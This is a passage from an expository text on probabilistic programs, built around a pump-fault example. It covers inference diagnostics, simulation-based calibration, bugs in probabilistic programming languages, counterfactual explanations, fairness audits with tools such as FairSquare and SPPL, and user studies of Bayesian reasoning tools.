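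### Variational inference

Instead of sampling, variational inference searches a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. A common choice is the family in which all the latent variables are independent. In the pump example, the closest member by the usual measure of distance gives a probability of 0.79 for a pump fault and 0.05 for a broken sensor, whereas the true posteriors are 0.71 and 0.15. The pump fault and the broken sensor are competing explanations of the alarm. A distribution with independent variables cannot represent this, so the method overstates the probability of the more likely one. The operator would still stop the pump, but anyone using the output to decide whether to test the sensor would think it hardly more likely to be broken than before the alarm.

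More computation does not correct this error, because the search has already found the best member of the family. The result is easy to read, with two probabilities in place of thousands of draws. But an inspector cannot tell how far it is from the true posterior, even knowing that the search has converged.

### When chains agree

Despite the guarantee that MCMC engines converge eventually, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, warn that in finite time their behaviour "can be almost arbitrarily bad". Users therefore run several chains from different starting points and compare them. The most common measure is R-hat, which compares the spread of all the draws together with the spread inside each chain:

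R-hat = √( ( (N−1)/N × W + V ) / W )

N is the number of draws per chain, W is the average variance within a chain, and V is the variance of the chains' averages. If all the chains cover the same region, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. The usual version splits each chain in half first, so it also detects a chain that drifts.

The R-hat formula compares the chains' averages, so it can miss other differences between them. Vehtari and colleagues simulated sets of four chains in which one chain had a third of the variance of the others. In 1,000 repetitions, R-hat stayed well under 1.1, the traditional limit. They propose a version based on the ranks of the draws, which detects the problem. They also recommend running at least four chains and requiring an R-hat below 1.01.

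Vehtari and colleagues also recommend an effective sample size above 400. Successive draws in a chain resemble each other, and the effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would contain the same information. For the pump, 400 independent draws give a standard error of about 0.02, which is easily precise enough for the operator's threshold of 0.4 but not nearly precise enough for the manager's close decision. Chains can also settle in the middle of a distribution before they do in its tails, so Vehtari and colleagues measure the tails separately. This matters when a decision depends on a rare disaster.

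Neither measure detects a region that no chain has visited. Suppose that another gauge on the pump shows how far the shaft is out of line, but not in which direction:

```
x = sample(normal(0.2, 1))           # displacement in mm
observe(normal(abs(x), 0.1), 2.0)    # the gauge ignores the sign
```

The posterior has one narrow peak near +2 and another near −2. The prior leans slightly towards positive values, so the positive peak holds about 69% of the probability and the negative peak about 31%. If four chains start at the prior mean of 0.2, all four move to the positive peak. To reach the negative peak in small moves, a chain would have to pass through values near zero, where the posterior density is more than 10⁸⁰ times lower, so in practice none will. R-hat is then 1.00, the effective sample size can run into the thousands, and the engine estimates the probability of a negative displacement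 as 0 when it is actually 0.31.

Starting the chains at scattered points helps, but if each chain is equally likely to end in either peak, all four will still end in the same peak one time in eight. If they split, R-hat is clearly too high and the effective sample size drops to about two, the number of peaks the chains have found. But pooling two chains from each peak gives each peak a probability of 50%, which reflects only where the chains started.

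*Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (Yao, Vehtari and Gelman, 2020) proposes weighting the chains by how well they predict held-out data. It cautions that the result can differ from the Bayesian posterior even with unlimited computation. For the shaft, both peaks predict the gauge equally well, so weighting them by prediction cannot recover the 69%.

Here, reading the model helps the inspector check the inference engine. Anyone who sees `abs` in the second line can expect two peaks and check whether the chains found both. Rejection sampling would find both too, because it draws x from the prior each time.

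HMC allows an additional check, because the imaginary ball's energy should stay constant along its path. Where the landscape curves too sharply for the step size, the calculated energy jumps and the software reports a divergent transition. This often reveals a narrow region that the chain cannot enter properly. The shaft program can pass this check too, because each peak is smooth on its own.

Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, describe convergence diagnosis as "an essentially unsolved problem". They compute R-hat at different quantiles of the distribution, which detects some convergence failures that other versions miss, but the result still depends on which regions the chains have visited.

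### Simulated cases with known answers

A probabilistic program can generate data as well as explain them, so a tester can simulate cases in which the true latent values are known. One such case says little about whether the inference engine works. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that a correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty. If a faulty engine produces intervals that are much too wide, they will nearly always contain the true value, and the engine will appear to work.

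Simulation-based calibration repeats the test many times. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw a true value for each latent variable from the prior.
2. Run the program forwards from those values to simulate a dataset.
3. Have the engine draw, say, 100 posterior values from that dataset.
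4. Count how many of the 100 lie below the true value.

If the engine is correct, every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and a histogram of many repetitions is flat. A U shape means the posteriors are too narrow on average, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. A slope indicates bias.

The procedure works because correct posteriors, averaged over all the data the model can produce, equal the prior. For the pump, the average probability of a fault over many simulated pumps must be 0.02. The strategy that never draws a broken sensor gives an average of 0.025. This gap reaches two standard errors after about 2,000 simulated pumps, so the test can detect an error that the strategy's own standard error did not reveal. The test would also detect the error in the shaft program's chains, because about 42% of the simulated displacements would be negative while the chains would produce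 mostly positive ones.

Talts and colleagues found errors of this kind in real engines. On a simple linear regression, Stan's variational engine badly underestimated the slope, while HMC passed. Their most instructive example for an inspector uses a standard dataset on coaching in eight schools. The model estimates an effect for each school and a quantity τ for how much the schools differ. When τ is close to zero, the effects have to be almost equal, and the posterior narrows into a funnel that is hard for chains to enter. HMC's draws of τ were biased. Rewriting the program to express each effect as the average plus τ times a standard random number removed the bias. Both versions make the same assumptions about the schools, so a reviewer who compared only those assumptions would have no reason to prefer either version.

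An approximation may also be adequate for one population but poor for another. Talts and colleagues tested a fast deterministic method on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya and found a slight bias. They considered the method good enough for a country where prevalence is about 5%, but not for one like Australia, where it is 0.1% and most of the survey counts would be zero.

The test misses some errors. An engine that ignored the readings and always returned 0.02 for the pump would pass, because its average is exactly right. The choice of quantities to compare determines which errors a tester can detect, and *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) studies this choice. Adding a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood, reveals this engine's error. The histograms also check only one quantity at a time, and the test requires a lot of computation.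 Three of the four experiments by Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulated datasets each, with a separate inference for every one. Even a perfect result would not show whether real pumps behave as the program assumes.

Another weakness is that the simulated cases may not resemble the one at hand. Only 1.8% of simulated pumps show both an alarm and a high temperature, so the test mostly checks the engine on readings unlike the operator's. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to check the inference for the data actually observed. This seems more relevant to a person affected by a decision, since an engine that is accurate on average may still be wrong in their case.

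### Bugs in the languages themselves

All these errors can occur even when the software works as designed. In *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems*, Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018) looked for bugs in the software itself. They first reviewed past fixes in Stan, Pyro and Edward, a language built on the neural-network library TensorFlow, and identified 118 bugs specific to probabilistic inference. Of these, 35 concerned the accuracy of an algorithm or distribution, and are hard to notice because the program runs normally and returns a plausible but wrong answer.

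Dutta and colleagues then built ProbFuzz, a tool that fills in templates to generate thousands of small probabilistic programs, runs them in each language, and looks for crashes, invalid numbers and disagreements. Where possible, it also compares the results with those of PSI, an exact symbolic engine. The team used ProbFuzz to find and report 67 new bugs. When the paper appeared, developers had accepted 51 of them and rejected 8. Most of the bugs were failures to handle unusual dimensions or boundary values, and only five concerned accuracy.

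One generated program fits a line to data in which every y is exactly seven times x. Edward, Pyro and BUGS put the slope at about 7.0, while Stan put it at about 1.0. The program gave one variable a prior that allows only values between 0 and 1, but it did not declare those limits separately, which Stan's developers recommend doing. Stan therefore tried values outside the range, and its calculation broke down. Stan printed warnings, but it often prints the same warnings when the result is fine. Declaring the limits corrected the answer. A reader who knew the statistics but not Stan would have seen nothing wrong with the original program.

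Comparing engines can also miss errors. ProbFuzz compares posterior averages, so it can miss an engine that gets the average right and the spread wrong. Exact answers are available only for small programs. Engines built on the same library may also share its faults, and 30 of the accepted bugs were fixed in PyTorch, which Pyro uses. These results come from 2018 versions of the languages, so the counts do not describe current releases. Testing remains difficult in general because, as speakers at POPL (2018), a conference on programming languages, noted, a correct system can return an unexpected result on a particular run and a faulty one can return the expected result. They proposed proving such systems correct instead of testing them. A proof can rule out a wrong formula, but it does not ensure that a correct sampler runs long enough.

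A short program also depends on a lot of code that its reader never sees. *Storm* (Dutta, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a ten-line Stan program can execute more than 6,000 lines of Stan's own code. The paper's tool shortens a program that triggers a failure while preserving the failure. In one case, it reduced a 36-line model of topics and words to 12 lines that sample from a single distribution, so a developer can look up the right answer in a textbook.

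### Turning checks into routine tests

Most of these checks depend on someone choosing to run them and interpreting a plot. Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) tried to automate that judgment in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*. They turned 17 checks from *Statistical Rethinking*, a widely used textbook, into pass/fail tests. One tests whether the posterior has a single peak, another whether the posterior differs from the prior at all, and a third whether the engine can recover known values from simulated data. They applied the tests to 59 models in PyMC, a PPL built into Python.

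When inference is random, the same model might pass such a test on one run and fail it on the next. Jarma and colleagues ran each of 123 pairs of test and model 200 times, and only six gave inconsistent results. All six involved complex models from a benchmark collection, so the tests may be least reliable where people need them most. They also selected or built models so that every check had at least one pass and one failure. The study therefore shows that the checks can work automatically, but not how many errors they would find in ordinary use. *ProbTest* (2025) addresses a related problem for programs with random behaviour in general. It replaces the habit of rerunning a test an arbitrary number of times with a method that offers statistical guarantees.

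Jarma and colleagues then used a standard tool to create 3,797 altered versions of the models, each containing a common coding error such as a minus sign in place of a multiplication sign. Most crashed before they could be tested. The versions that ran and passed had almost the same distributions as the originals, and most of the 17 checks never caught a planted error. Changing a number in the model was the most effective way to make a test fail. Ordinary coding errors tend to stop a probabilistic program, whereas a wrong number in a prior changes the answer without stopping the program. A team that relies on standard software tests would therefore probably miss the errors that matter most for a decision.

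## Explanations, counterfactuals and audits computed from the program

An operator who trusts the engine's figure of 0.71 may still want to know why the pump has to stop. With a probabilistic program, the operator can get an explanation by running another query on the model and engine that produced the decision. The operator can ask which hidden events probably led to the readings, which reading made the difference, or whether the alarm would have sounded with a better sensor. The explanation shares the decision's assumptions, unlike the imitations of black boxes that Rudin criticizes. But these are different questions, and a reader can easily mistake the answer to one for the answer to another.

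### The most probable causes

The most probable explanation is the combination of latent values with the highest posterior probability. For the pump after both readings, it is a faulty bearing and a working sensor, with probability 0.69. After the alarm alone, it is a sound bearing and a working sensor (a chance false alarm), with probability 0.39.

A single history can summarize the posterior poorly. The manager who expects a breakdown to cost 80 should stop the pump after the alarm alone, but in the most probable explanation nothing is wrong with the pump. With the technician's fault rate of 5%, the most probable history after the alarm includes a faulty bearing (0.46), yet the bearing is more likely to be sound than faulty (0.52 against 0.48), because the probability of a sound bearing is split between a broken sensor and a chance false alarm.

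Probabilistic logic programs allow smaller explanations. A ProbLog program consists of independent probabilistic facts and ordinary logical rules, and *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) defines an explanation as a minimal set of those facts that, together with the rules, proves the query. In the burglary example, Mary's call has two explanations: an earthquake happened and she heard the alarm, with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or a burglary happened and she heard the alarm, with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Each explanation omits the facts its proof does not need, so the earthquake explanation applies whether or not there was also a burglary. The two probabilities add up to 0.21, more than the 0.196 probability of a call, because the sum counts twice the case in which both events happened and Mary heard the alarm (0.014).

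A person can check such a proof rule by rule without knowing any statistics. Large programs have too many proofs to list, but a partial list can still be informative. *Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2015) describes a method that searches for the most probable explanations of a query and of its negation until time runs out. For Mary's call, the best explanation alone shows that the probability is at least 0.14. The best explanation for no call, that there was neither a burglary nor an earthquake, has probability 0.72, so the probability of a call is at most 0.28. The explanations not yet found can therefore add at most 0.14 to the probability of a call.

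### Which readings mattered

The likelihood ratios of 17.3 for the alarm and 7 for the temperature measure how much each reading contributed. Their logarithms add up, and on that scale the alarm supplies 59% of the evidence for a fault. Percentage points are more familiar but less reliable, because whichever reading is considered last accounts for most of the increase. If the alarm comes first, it adds 24 points to the probability of a fault and the temperature adds 45. If the temperature comes first, it adds 10 points and the alarm adds 59.

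Even logarithms don't help with the question of whether the sensor is broken, because a high temperature is considerable evidence about the sensor after an alarm but no evidence on its own. No single number can describe the temperature's contribution, since it depends on what else the operator knows.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why stop the pump rather than let it run?" by finding a small change in the readings that would reverse the decision. The probability of a fault would be 0.11 if the alarm sounded but the temperature were normal, and 0.01 if the temperature were high but the alarm were silent. Either change would keep the pump running, so the decision to stop it depended on both readings. Such explanations are useful to people who want to know what would have changed their result. Papantonis's doctoral thesis, *Transparency* (2023), gives an algorithm that provably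 finds valid changes of this kind for classifiers built on certain probability models. The algorithm also accepts constraints fixed in advance, which could, for example, exclude changes that lower a loan applicant's age.

In these explanations, only the reading changes, and the pump stays as it is. If the operator hosed the casing with cold water, the thermometer would show a normal temperature and the program would recommend running the pump, but the bearing would still be just as damaged. The statement "a normal temperature would have reversed the decision" is therefore not advice about the pump.

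### Explanations fitted to what the listener believes

A complete list of reasons is often more than the listener needs. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "monolithic" explanations, which ignore the listener's beliefs, from "model-reconciling" ones, which take them into account. In the paper's logical version, a monolithic explanation is a minimal set of the system's statements from which the conclusion follows. A model-reconciling explanation consists of statements to add to the listener's beliefs and statements to remove from them, so that the conclusion follows from the revised beliefs.

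Suppose an operator has heard the alarm and knows that an alarm and a high temperature together are a reason to stop the pump, but believes the temperature is normal. The explanation adds "the temperature is high" to the operator's beliefs and removes "the temperature is normal". For a colleague who knows about the alarm and the high temperature but not the rule, the explanation is just the rule.

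A system can only estimate what the listener believes, so Vasileiou and colleagues give a weight to each statement in its model of the listener's beliefs. The probability of a possible state of the world is proportional to the exponential of the total weight of the statements that are true in it. If the model contains a single statement with a weight of 2.2, that statement has a probability of about 0.9, because e²·² is about 9 and the odds that it is true are therefore about 9 to 1. The system then looks for an explanation that makes the conclusion more probable for the listener and conflicts as little as possible with what the listener probably believes.

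The method assumes that the system's own model is correct, which is strange for a tool meant to help people contest decisions. If the pump's owner used it to explain "keep running" to the technician, the explanation would be meant to lower his estimate of the fault rate from 5% to the program's 2%. If the maintenance records supported the technician, a successful explanation would lead him to abandon a true belief. Showing him both numbers and the records would probably be better, because the same comparison could then be used to correct the program.

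### What would have happened to this pump

A counterfactual query concerns what would have happened in this very case had one thing been different. Perov, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *MultiVerse*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in answering it in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden state of the case from the evidence.
2. Intervention: force one variable to a new value, whatever its usual causes.
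3. Prediction: rerun the parts of the program that depend on that variable, and keep everything else as inferred.

The hidden state has to include the chance events inside the sensor. The original pump program leaves these implicit in the probability of an alarm, so its author has to write them out as separate random choices:

```
fault    = sample(flip(0.02))
broken   = sample(flip(0.05))
n_broken = sample(flip(0.5))     # would a broken sensor sound?
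n_fault  = sample(flip(0.95))    # would a working one detect a fault?
n_sound  = sample(flip(0.03))    # would a working one sound falsely?
alarm    = n_broken if broken else (n_fault if fault else n_sound)
```

Before any evidence is observed, the alarm sounds with probability 0.071. If the owner guarantees a working sensor, this falls to 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.048. This is an intervention without abduction, and it describes pumps in general. The operator wants to know whether the alarm on one particular pump, which has sounded while the temperature is high, would have sounded had the sensor been working.

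| Bearing | Sensor | Posterior | Chance that a working sensor would have sounded | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | broken | 0.019 | 0.95 | 0.018 |
| faulty | working | 0.693 | 1 | 0.693 |
| sound | broken | 0.134 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| sound | working | 0.153 | 1 | 0.153 |

The answer is 0.87. If the sensor was in fact working, the intervention changes nothing, so the alarm still sounds. If it was broken, the program has to use `n_fault` or `n_sound`, and the actual alarm gives no information about either.

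The same method can show whether the alarm depended on the fault. If the bearing had not been faulty, the alarm would still have sounded with probability 0.33, either because the sensor was broken or because of a chance false alarm. So the probability that this alarm depended on a fault is 0.67, slightly below the 0.71 probability that the bearing was faulty.

The abduction step needs the joint posterior, including how the latent variables depend on one another, so Perov and colleagues caution that simple variational methods are poorly suited to counterfactuals. The variational approximation for the pump, which treats the latent variables as independent, would answer the operator's question with 0.99 instead of 0.87.

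The 0.87 also depends on the assumption that the chance events in a broken sensor are independent of those in a working one, which the original program did not need. They may not be independent, since a strong vibration could set off both. The assumption hardly matters in this example, because any relationship between the two that is consistent with the stated probabilities gives an answer between 0.864 and 0.874.

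In other cases this assumption determines the answer. Suppose each of two lubricants keeps half of all worn bearings running for a year, and a bearing treated with the first has survived. The probability that it would also have survived with the second is 0.5 if the chance events are independent, 1 if the same sturdy bearings survive with either lubricant, and 0 if each lubricant saves exactly the bearings that the other fails to save. No experiment on survival rates can distinguish these possibilities, because no bearing can spend the same year with both lubricants. The probability can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, whereas for the pump the range is narrow. An inspector who sees a counterfactual probability should ask for its range over all such assumptions.

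### Software for counterfactual queries

An ordinary PPL can answer counterfactual queries, but the user has to assemble the steps by hand. Perov and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no major engine supported counterfactual inference directly. Pyro has an operator for interventions, but in their example the user still has to infer the posterior, draw from it again, and modify the model to accept the inferred values. The user can make a mistake at any of these steps, and someone reading the original model would not see it.

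In the prototype, MultiVerse, the user writes the model once and adds separate lines for what to observe, what to change and what to predict. The engine draws many weighted runs given the evidence, makes the change in each run, recomputes whatever depends on it, and averages the results using the original weights. This takes about twice as many runs of the program as ordinary inference. An inspector can read each run as a pair of histories, for example "sound bearing, broken sensor, alarm" next to "sound bearing, working sensor, silence".

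MultiVerse also handles the hidden noise. In one example, Y is the sum of X, Z and a noise term, where X and Z have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the noise has standard deviation 2. The user observes that Y is 1.23 and asks what Y would have been had Z been −2.52. In each run, the engine sets the noise to the value that makes the sum match the observation. The exact answer is about −1.50. An engine that kept the inferred X but drew new noise would answer −2.32, because it would discard what the observation revealed about the noise.

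Setting the noise this way also wastes fewer runs. In 1,000 runs of this example, the effective sample size was 15 for a plain Pyro version, 823 for a Pyro version with a handwritten proposal for the noise, and 885 for MultiVerse. Perov and colleagues then generated 1,000 random models with 15 random choices each and computed the exact answers by enumeration. With 5,000 samples, MultiVerse took about a fourteenth of Pyro's time per sample, after adjusting for its use of 16 processors, and its optimised version had an average error of 0.0054, against 0.0072 for Pyro. They used Pyro as a beginner would, and acknowledge that more expert code could close some of the gap. The experiment is evidence that the computation is accurate on small models with yes-or-no variables. By default, MultiVerse assumes that every run makes the same random choices, which excludes programs such as BLOG's urn with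 an unknown number of balls.

Others have built the queries into a language or a library. Perov and colleagues describe Omega as a new language for counterfactual inference that focuses on carefully defined syntax and meaning. ChiRho, a later library, adds causal queries to Pyro. Users of these tools don't have to write the steps by hand, but they still have to supply the noise assumptions.

### Audits of a whole population

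The explanations so far concern one pump, but an auditor usually wants to know how a decision rule treats every case it could apply to. If the pump program always has both readings, it stops 65% of faulty pumps and 0.5% of sound ones, and both figures follow directly from the model. When a rule decides about people, an auditor can compare groups by computing these rates for each one.

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, use two programs for this. One is the decision program. The other is a population model, a probabilistic program that generates random applicants. The hiring rule counts as fair if

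P(hired | minority and qualified) / P(hired | not minority and qualified) > 1 − ε

where ε is a small tolerance. In their introductory example, which leaves out the condition about qualifications, the rule hires anyone from a top-five college. It also hires anyone whose years of experience, minus the rank of their college, exceed −5. It never reads the applicant's ethnicity. But in the population model, members of the minority tend to attend colleges ranked five places lower, and the rule turns out to be unfair at a tolerance of 0.1. When Albarghouthi and colleagues multiplied experience by five in the rule, so that the college mattered less, it became provably fair.

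Their tool, FairSquare, proves such verdicts with geometry. On a chart with college rank on one axis and experience on the other, the applicants whom the rule hires fill a region with a slanted edge. The probability of that region is hard to compute, but the probability of a rectangle is just the product of the probabilities of two intervals. FairSquare packs non-overlapping rectangles into the region, and their total probability is a lower bound on the chance of being hired. It also packs rectangles outside the region, and one minus their total probability is an upper bound. The tool adds rectangles until the bounds on the ratio are both on the same side of 1 − ε, so it can often stop early, without computing the exact ratio.

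FairSquare accepts decision trees, support vector machines (classifiers that compare a weighted sum with a threshold) and neural networks, but not programs with loops of unlimited length. In the published version of the paper, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) trained such classifiers on census data to predict high incomes, then tested whether they were fair to women. Testing them with three population models and a tolerance of 0.15 gave 39 problems. FairSquare settled 32 within 15 minutes each, proving the classifier fair in 21 and unfair in 11. It handled a neural network with two inputs and two hidden units, but not one with three inputs. For one support vector machine with six variables, after 15 minutes it had shown only that the ratio was between 0.02 and 35.

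The verdicts depended heavily on the population model. None of the decision trees used a person's sex as an input, so each is fair in a population where all the attributes are independent. In a more realistic model with correlated attributes, several of the trees were unfair. An organisation could therefore pass the audit by choosing a population model in which its decision rule is fair, and the proof would still be valid. An inspector has to examine the population model as critically as the decision rule.

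VeriFair, another tool, estimates the ratio from random samples. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), FairSquare gives the stronger guarantee in theory because it never answers incorrectly, whereas VeriFair has a small chance of error that the user sets in advance. But VeriFair can audit much larger systems, including a deep neural network more than 100,000 times larger than any that earlier tools had verified, according to the abstract in the programme of SPLASH (2019), a software conference.

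*SPPL* (Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka, 2020), by contrast, computes the ratio exactly for a restricted class of programs. It translates each program into an expression made of sums and products. A sum represents a choice between alternatives, a product represents independent parts, and the leaves are simple distributions of one variable.

In their example, a student is equally likely to come from India or the United States. Indian grades run from 0 to 10, and 10% of Indian students have a perfect score. American grades run from 0 to 4, and 15% of American students have a perfect score. The remaining grades are spread evenly over each range. Suppose the student is known to be either an American with a grade above 3 or someone with a grade above 8 but below 10. The Indian branch contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 and the American branch 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.25) ≈ 0.18, so the student is Indian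 with probability 0.33. SPPL does this arithmetic automatically and returns another expression of the same type, which an auditor can query further without starting again.

The restrictions are severe. SPPL rules out unbounded loops, arithmetic that combines several random variables, and most continuous priors on a distribution's parameters. It therefore cannot express neural networks, support vector machines, BLOG's urn, or a regression with unknown coefficients. Decision trees fit because they usually test one variable at a time. Saad and colleagues compared the three tools on 15 problems with decision trees:

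| Tool | What it also accepts | What it returns | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSquare | Small neural networks | A proof, or no answer | 1.4 to 264 seconds, with one timeout |
| VeriFair | Large neural networks | A verdict with a small chance of error | 0.9 to 152 seconds |
| SPPL | No neural networks | The exact ratio | 0.01 to 0.12 seconds |

SPPL was up to 2,900 times faster than FairSquare and 3,500 times faster than VeriFair. Saad and colleagues say that all three reached the same verdicts. However, they list the smallest tree as unfair in the population with independent attributes, while Albarghouthi and colleagues had proved it fair. A tree that doesn't use a person's sex must have a ratio of exactly 1 in that population, so Saad and colleagues' entry is probably a misprint or refers to a different version of the tree.

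Exact answers matter most when the group is small. In another experiment, Saad and colleagues estimated the probabilities of rare events by rejection sampling in BLOG. Some estimates had not converged when time ran out, while SPPL computed each exact answer in less than two milliseconds. An auditor who samples a population faces the same difficulty with a minority that rarely appears in the sample.

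SPPL gives up readability for this speed. The source program may fit on a page, but SPPL's expression for a model of heart disease has 6,257 nodes after simplification. Papantonis notes that people have come to treat models from this family as black boxes because their structure is hard to interpret, and proposes ways to convert them into diagrams people can inspect. This may not matter much for an audit, because the auditor can read the source program and check the ratio with another tool.

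### Using a program to explain another system

Most deployed AI systems are not probabilistic programs, but researchers can fit one to a learned system's behaviour and use it to explain that system. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a project called CAMEL that took this approach. The fitted program can answer all the queries above, so its explanations are richer than those of a fitted linear model. They may still be unfaithful, meaning that they don't describe how the original system works.

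This can happen with the classifier that learned from expert labels to stop the pump only when the alarm sounds and the temperature is high. The pump program makes the same decisions as the classifier for all four combinations of readings, and its explanation for stopping the pump is that the fault probability, 0.71, is above the threshold of 0.4. But the classifier contains neither a fault probability nor a threshold. The program would make the same decisions with any fault rate between about 0.55% and 10%, so the 2% it uses doesn't describe anything in the classifier.

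If the costs change, the fitted program's decisions can change but the classifier's cannot, so a user who relied on the program to predict the classifier could be wrong even though the two had agreed on every past case. Rudin's objection to imitations therefore applies here too, perhaps more strongly, because names such as `fault` and `cost_run` make the program look like a description of the classifier's mechanism.

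Data from inside the learned system could narrow the choice. If an engineer found an internal signal that rose and fell with the probability of a fault, and altering it changed the decisions as predicted, the explanation would have real support, which agreement on outputs alone doesn't provide. A fitted program is still useful as a summary of behaviour, as long as nobody presents it as the reason for a particular decision.

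### When the causal structure is wrong

An obvious objection to all of this is that a causal answer is only as good as the program's causal structure. Here is another way to write the relation between the bearing and the temperature:

```
hot   = sample(flip(0.112))
fault = sample(flip(0.125 if hot else 0.0068))
```

In the original program a fault heats the pump, whereas in this one heat damages the bearing. Apart from rounding, the two versions give every combination of fault and temperature the same probability. Combined with the same alarm, they give the same posterior of 0.71, the same contributions of the readings and the same decision. They would also pass the same population audits, because a fairness ratio depends only on how often things occur together. No convergence check, simulated case with a known answer or amount of data from pumps that nobody has interfered with can show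 which version is right.

The versions predict different results from interventions. If the owner installs a cooling system that keeps every pump at a normal temperature, the fault rate stays at 2% under the original program but falls to 0.7% under the reversed one. To find out which is right, the owner could cool some pumps chosen at random and later compare their bearings with those of the other pumps, or ask an engineer how bearings fail.

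This is a limit on every method that gives causal answers. But a program makes the disputed assumption visible, so an engineer who knows that friction causes the heat can see that the reversed version has the order wrong. This works only if people agree that the order of the lines is meant to be causal. Many authors choose whichever order is convenient for the calculation, and the posterior is the same either way. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) works on this problem for ProbLog and a related language, extending to them an existing causal reading of logical rules and a definition of intervening on a program.

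Even with such an agreement, a reader can dispute only the causes that the author included. Poor lubrication might both heat the pump and damage the bearing. Both versions of the program would then be wrong, and explanations computed from them would omit lubrication. Cooling the pump would remove the warning without protecting the bearing.

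## How well people understand probabilistic models

An explanation of the pump decision is useful only to someone who understands it. Three groups may want one, for different purposes. The modeller writes the program and has to notice when it doesn't mean what they intended. A domain expert, such as an engineer who knows how bearings fail but has never used a PPL, has to judge whether the assumptions are true. A person affected by the decision, such as someone who works next to the pump, needs to know whether they have grounds to object. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, compares readable models to charts, which also have to suit a particular audience and the problem it wants to solve. In most of the experiments below, students or members of the public stand in for one of these groups.

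### Seeing how the parts of a model are related

In 2020, three researchers at the University of Glasgow built a tool that draws a probabilistic program as a diagram. Each variable has a box that shows its prior as a curve in one tab and its posterior in another. A user can drag across part of one curve, for example the higher temperatures, and the other curves change to show what the model implies for those cases alone. The tool filters draws the engine has already stored, so a narrow selection may leave too few to be informative. If the engine had stored 400 posterior draws for the pump, selecting the cases with both a faulty bearing and a broken sensor would leave about eight.

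Taka, Stein and Williamson first illustrated the tool with invented scenarios, such as a logistics manager choosing between two tired drivers. In *Does Interactive Conditioning Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?* (2023), they tested its main feature on 26 people, who did not need to know statistics to take part. Everyone saw a grid of charts, one for each pair of variables, but only half could select a range in one chart and watch the others change.

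The participants answered 19 multiple-choice questions about three models. In the simplest, one variable sets the average temperature, another sets its spread, and a third is unrelated to it. The second model draws a number uniformly from a range whose limits depend on two other variables. The third is a multilevel regression of reaction times. Some questions asked only whether two variables were related, others asked in which direction, and the hardest asked for the form of the relationship. The unobserved variables had names like `a` and `b`, so nobody could guess the answers from the names.

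Interaction clearly improved accuracy on four of the 19 questions and slightly on two others. Five of these six concerned the second model, which had the least familiar structure. On one of those five, the odd shape of a chart led people in the static group to see a relationship between two unrelated variables. The static group had more training in statistics, so background probably doesn't explain the interactive group's higher accuracy. But with 13 people in each group, one person's answer changes the group's score by almost eight percentage points. Only about half of each group correctly answered the most complex question, which was about the regression formula.

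The interactive group also took longer on most questions and was more confident overall. Confidence tended to rise with accuracy across the questions, but on one question about the regression, the interactive group was much more confident without being more accurate. For someone deciding whether to trust a model, a tool that increases confidence without improving accuracy could be worse than no tool.

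Taka and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that also give reason for caution. In one, adding checkboxes to a static picture did not improve people's Bayesian reasoning, and in the other, letting people drag and drop parts of a tree diagram made it significantly worse. The second team suggested that operating the diagram took up attention that people needed for the problem.

### Building a model and reasoning with it

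Someone who builds a model may understand it better than someone who only looks at it. The BARD project, which the US intelligence community's research agency funded, developed a web application for building Bayesian networks. Users choose the variables, draw the arrows and enter the probabilities, and the software calculates the rest. Its developers compare it to a calculator because it combines people's beliefs without arithmetic errors but does not correct false beliefs.

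Cruz, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, tested a version of BARD for individuals on 59 lay people. Each worked on three problems with uncertain and partly conflicting evidence. One problem has the same structure as the pump's alarm, where evidence for a faulty bearing should make a broken sensor less likely. Twenty-nine people used BARD, while 30 controls received general advice on reasoning with probabilities and then wrote their answers in a blank document.

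On the problems' explicit questions, BARD users earned 48% of the marks and controls 20%. Glass' Δ, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the control group, was 1.62, which is very large. When the score also included marks for background information and justification, the averages were 48% and 32%, and Δ fell to 0.85. The software seems to have helped people find the right answer more than it helped them justify it. BARD users had up to three and a half hours of training, compared with an hour and a half for the controls, and still missed more than half of the marks.

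*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes a trial of the full BARD system, in which groups build networks together. The project randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams with BARD and 58 people to work alone with Google's office software. They worked on three problems over five weeks, and markers scored one report from each team or individual. The teams did better on all three problems, with a Δ of 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4. About half the participants in each condition dropped out before the end, and the comparison on the last problem included only 21 teams and 23 individuals.

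This trial cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of working in a group. If five people work separately and submit the best of their five reports, they should beat the average individual by about 1.2 standard deviations without any software, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution and the five can tell which report is best. The BARD teams had about five active members each week, so this effect alone could in principle account for more than half of each difference. The project's researchers think it highly unlikely that groups with ordinary software could have outperformed groups with BARD. That may be right, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the networks. The trial with individuals is better evidence of the networks' contribution.

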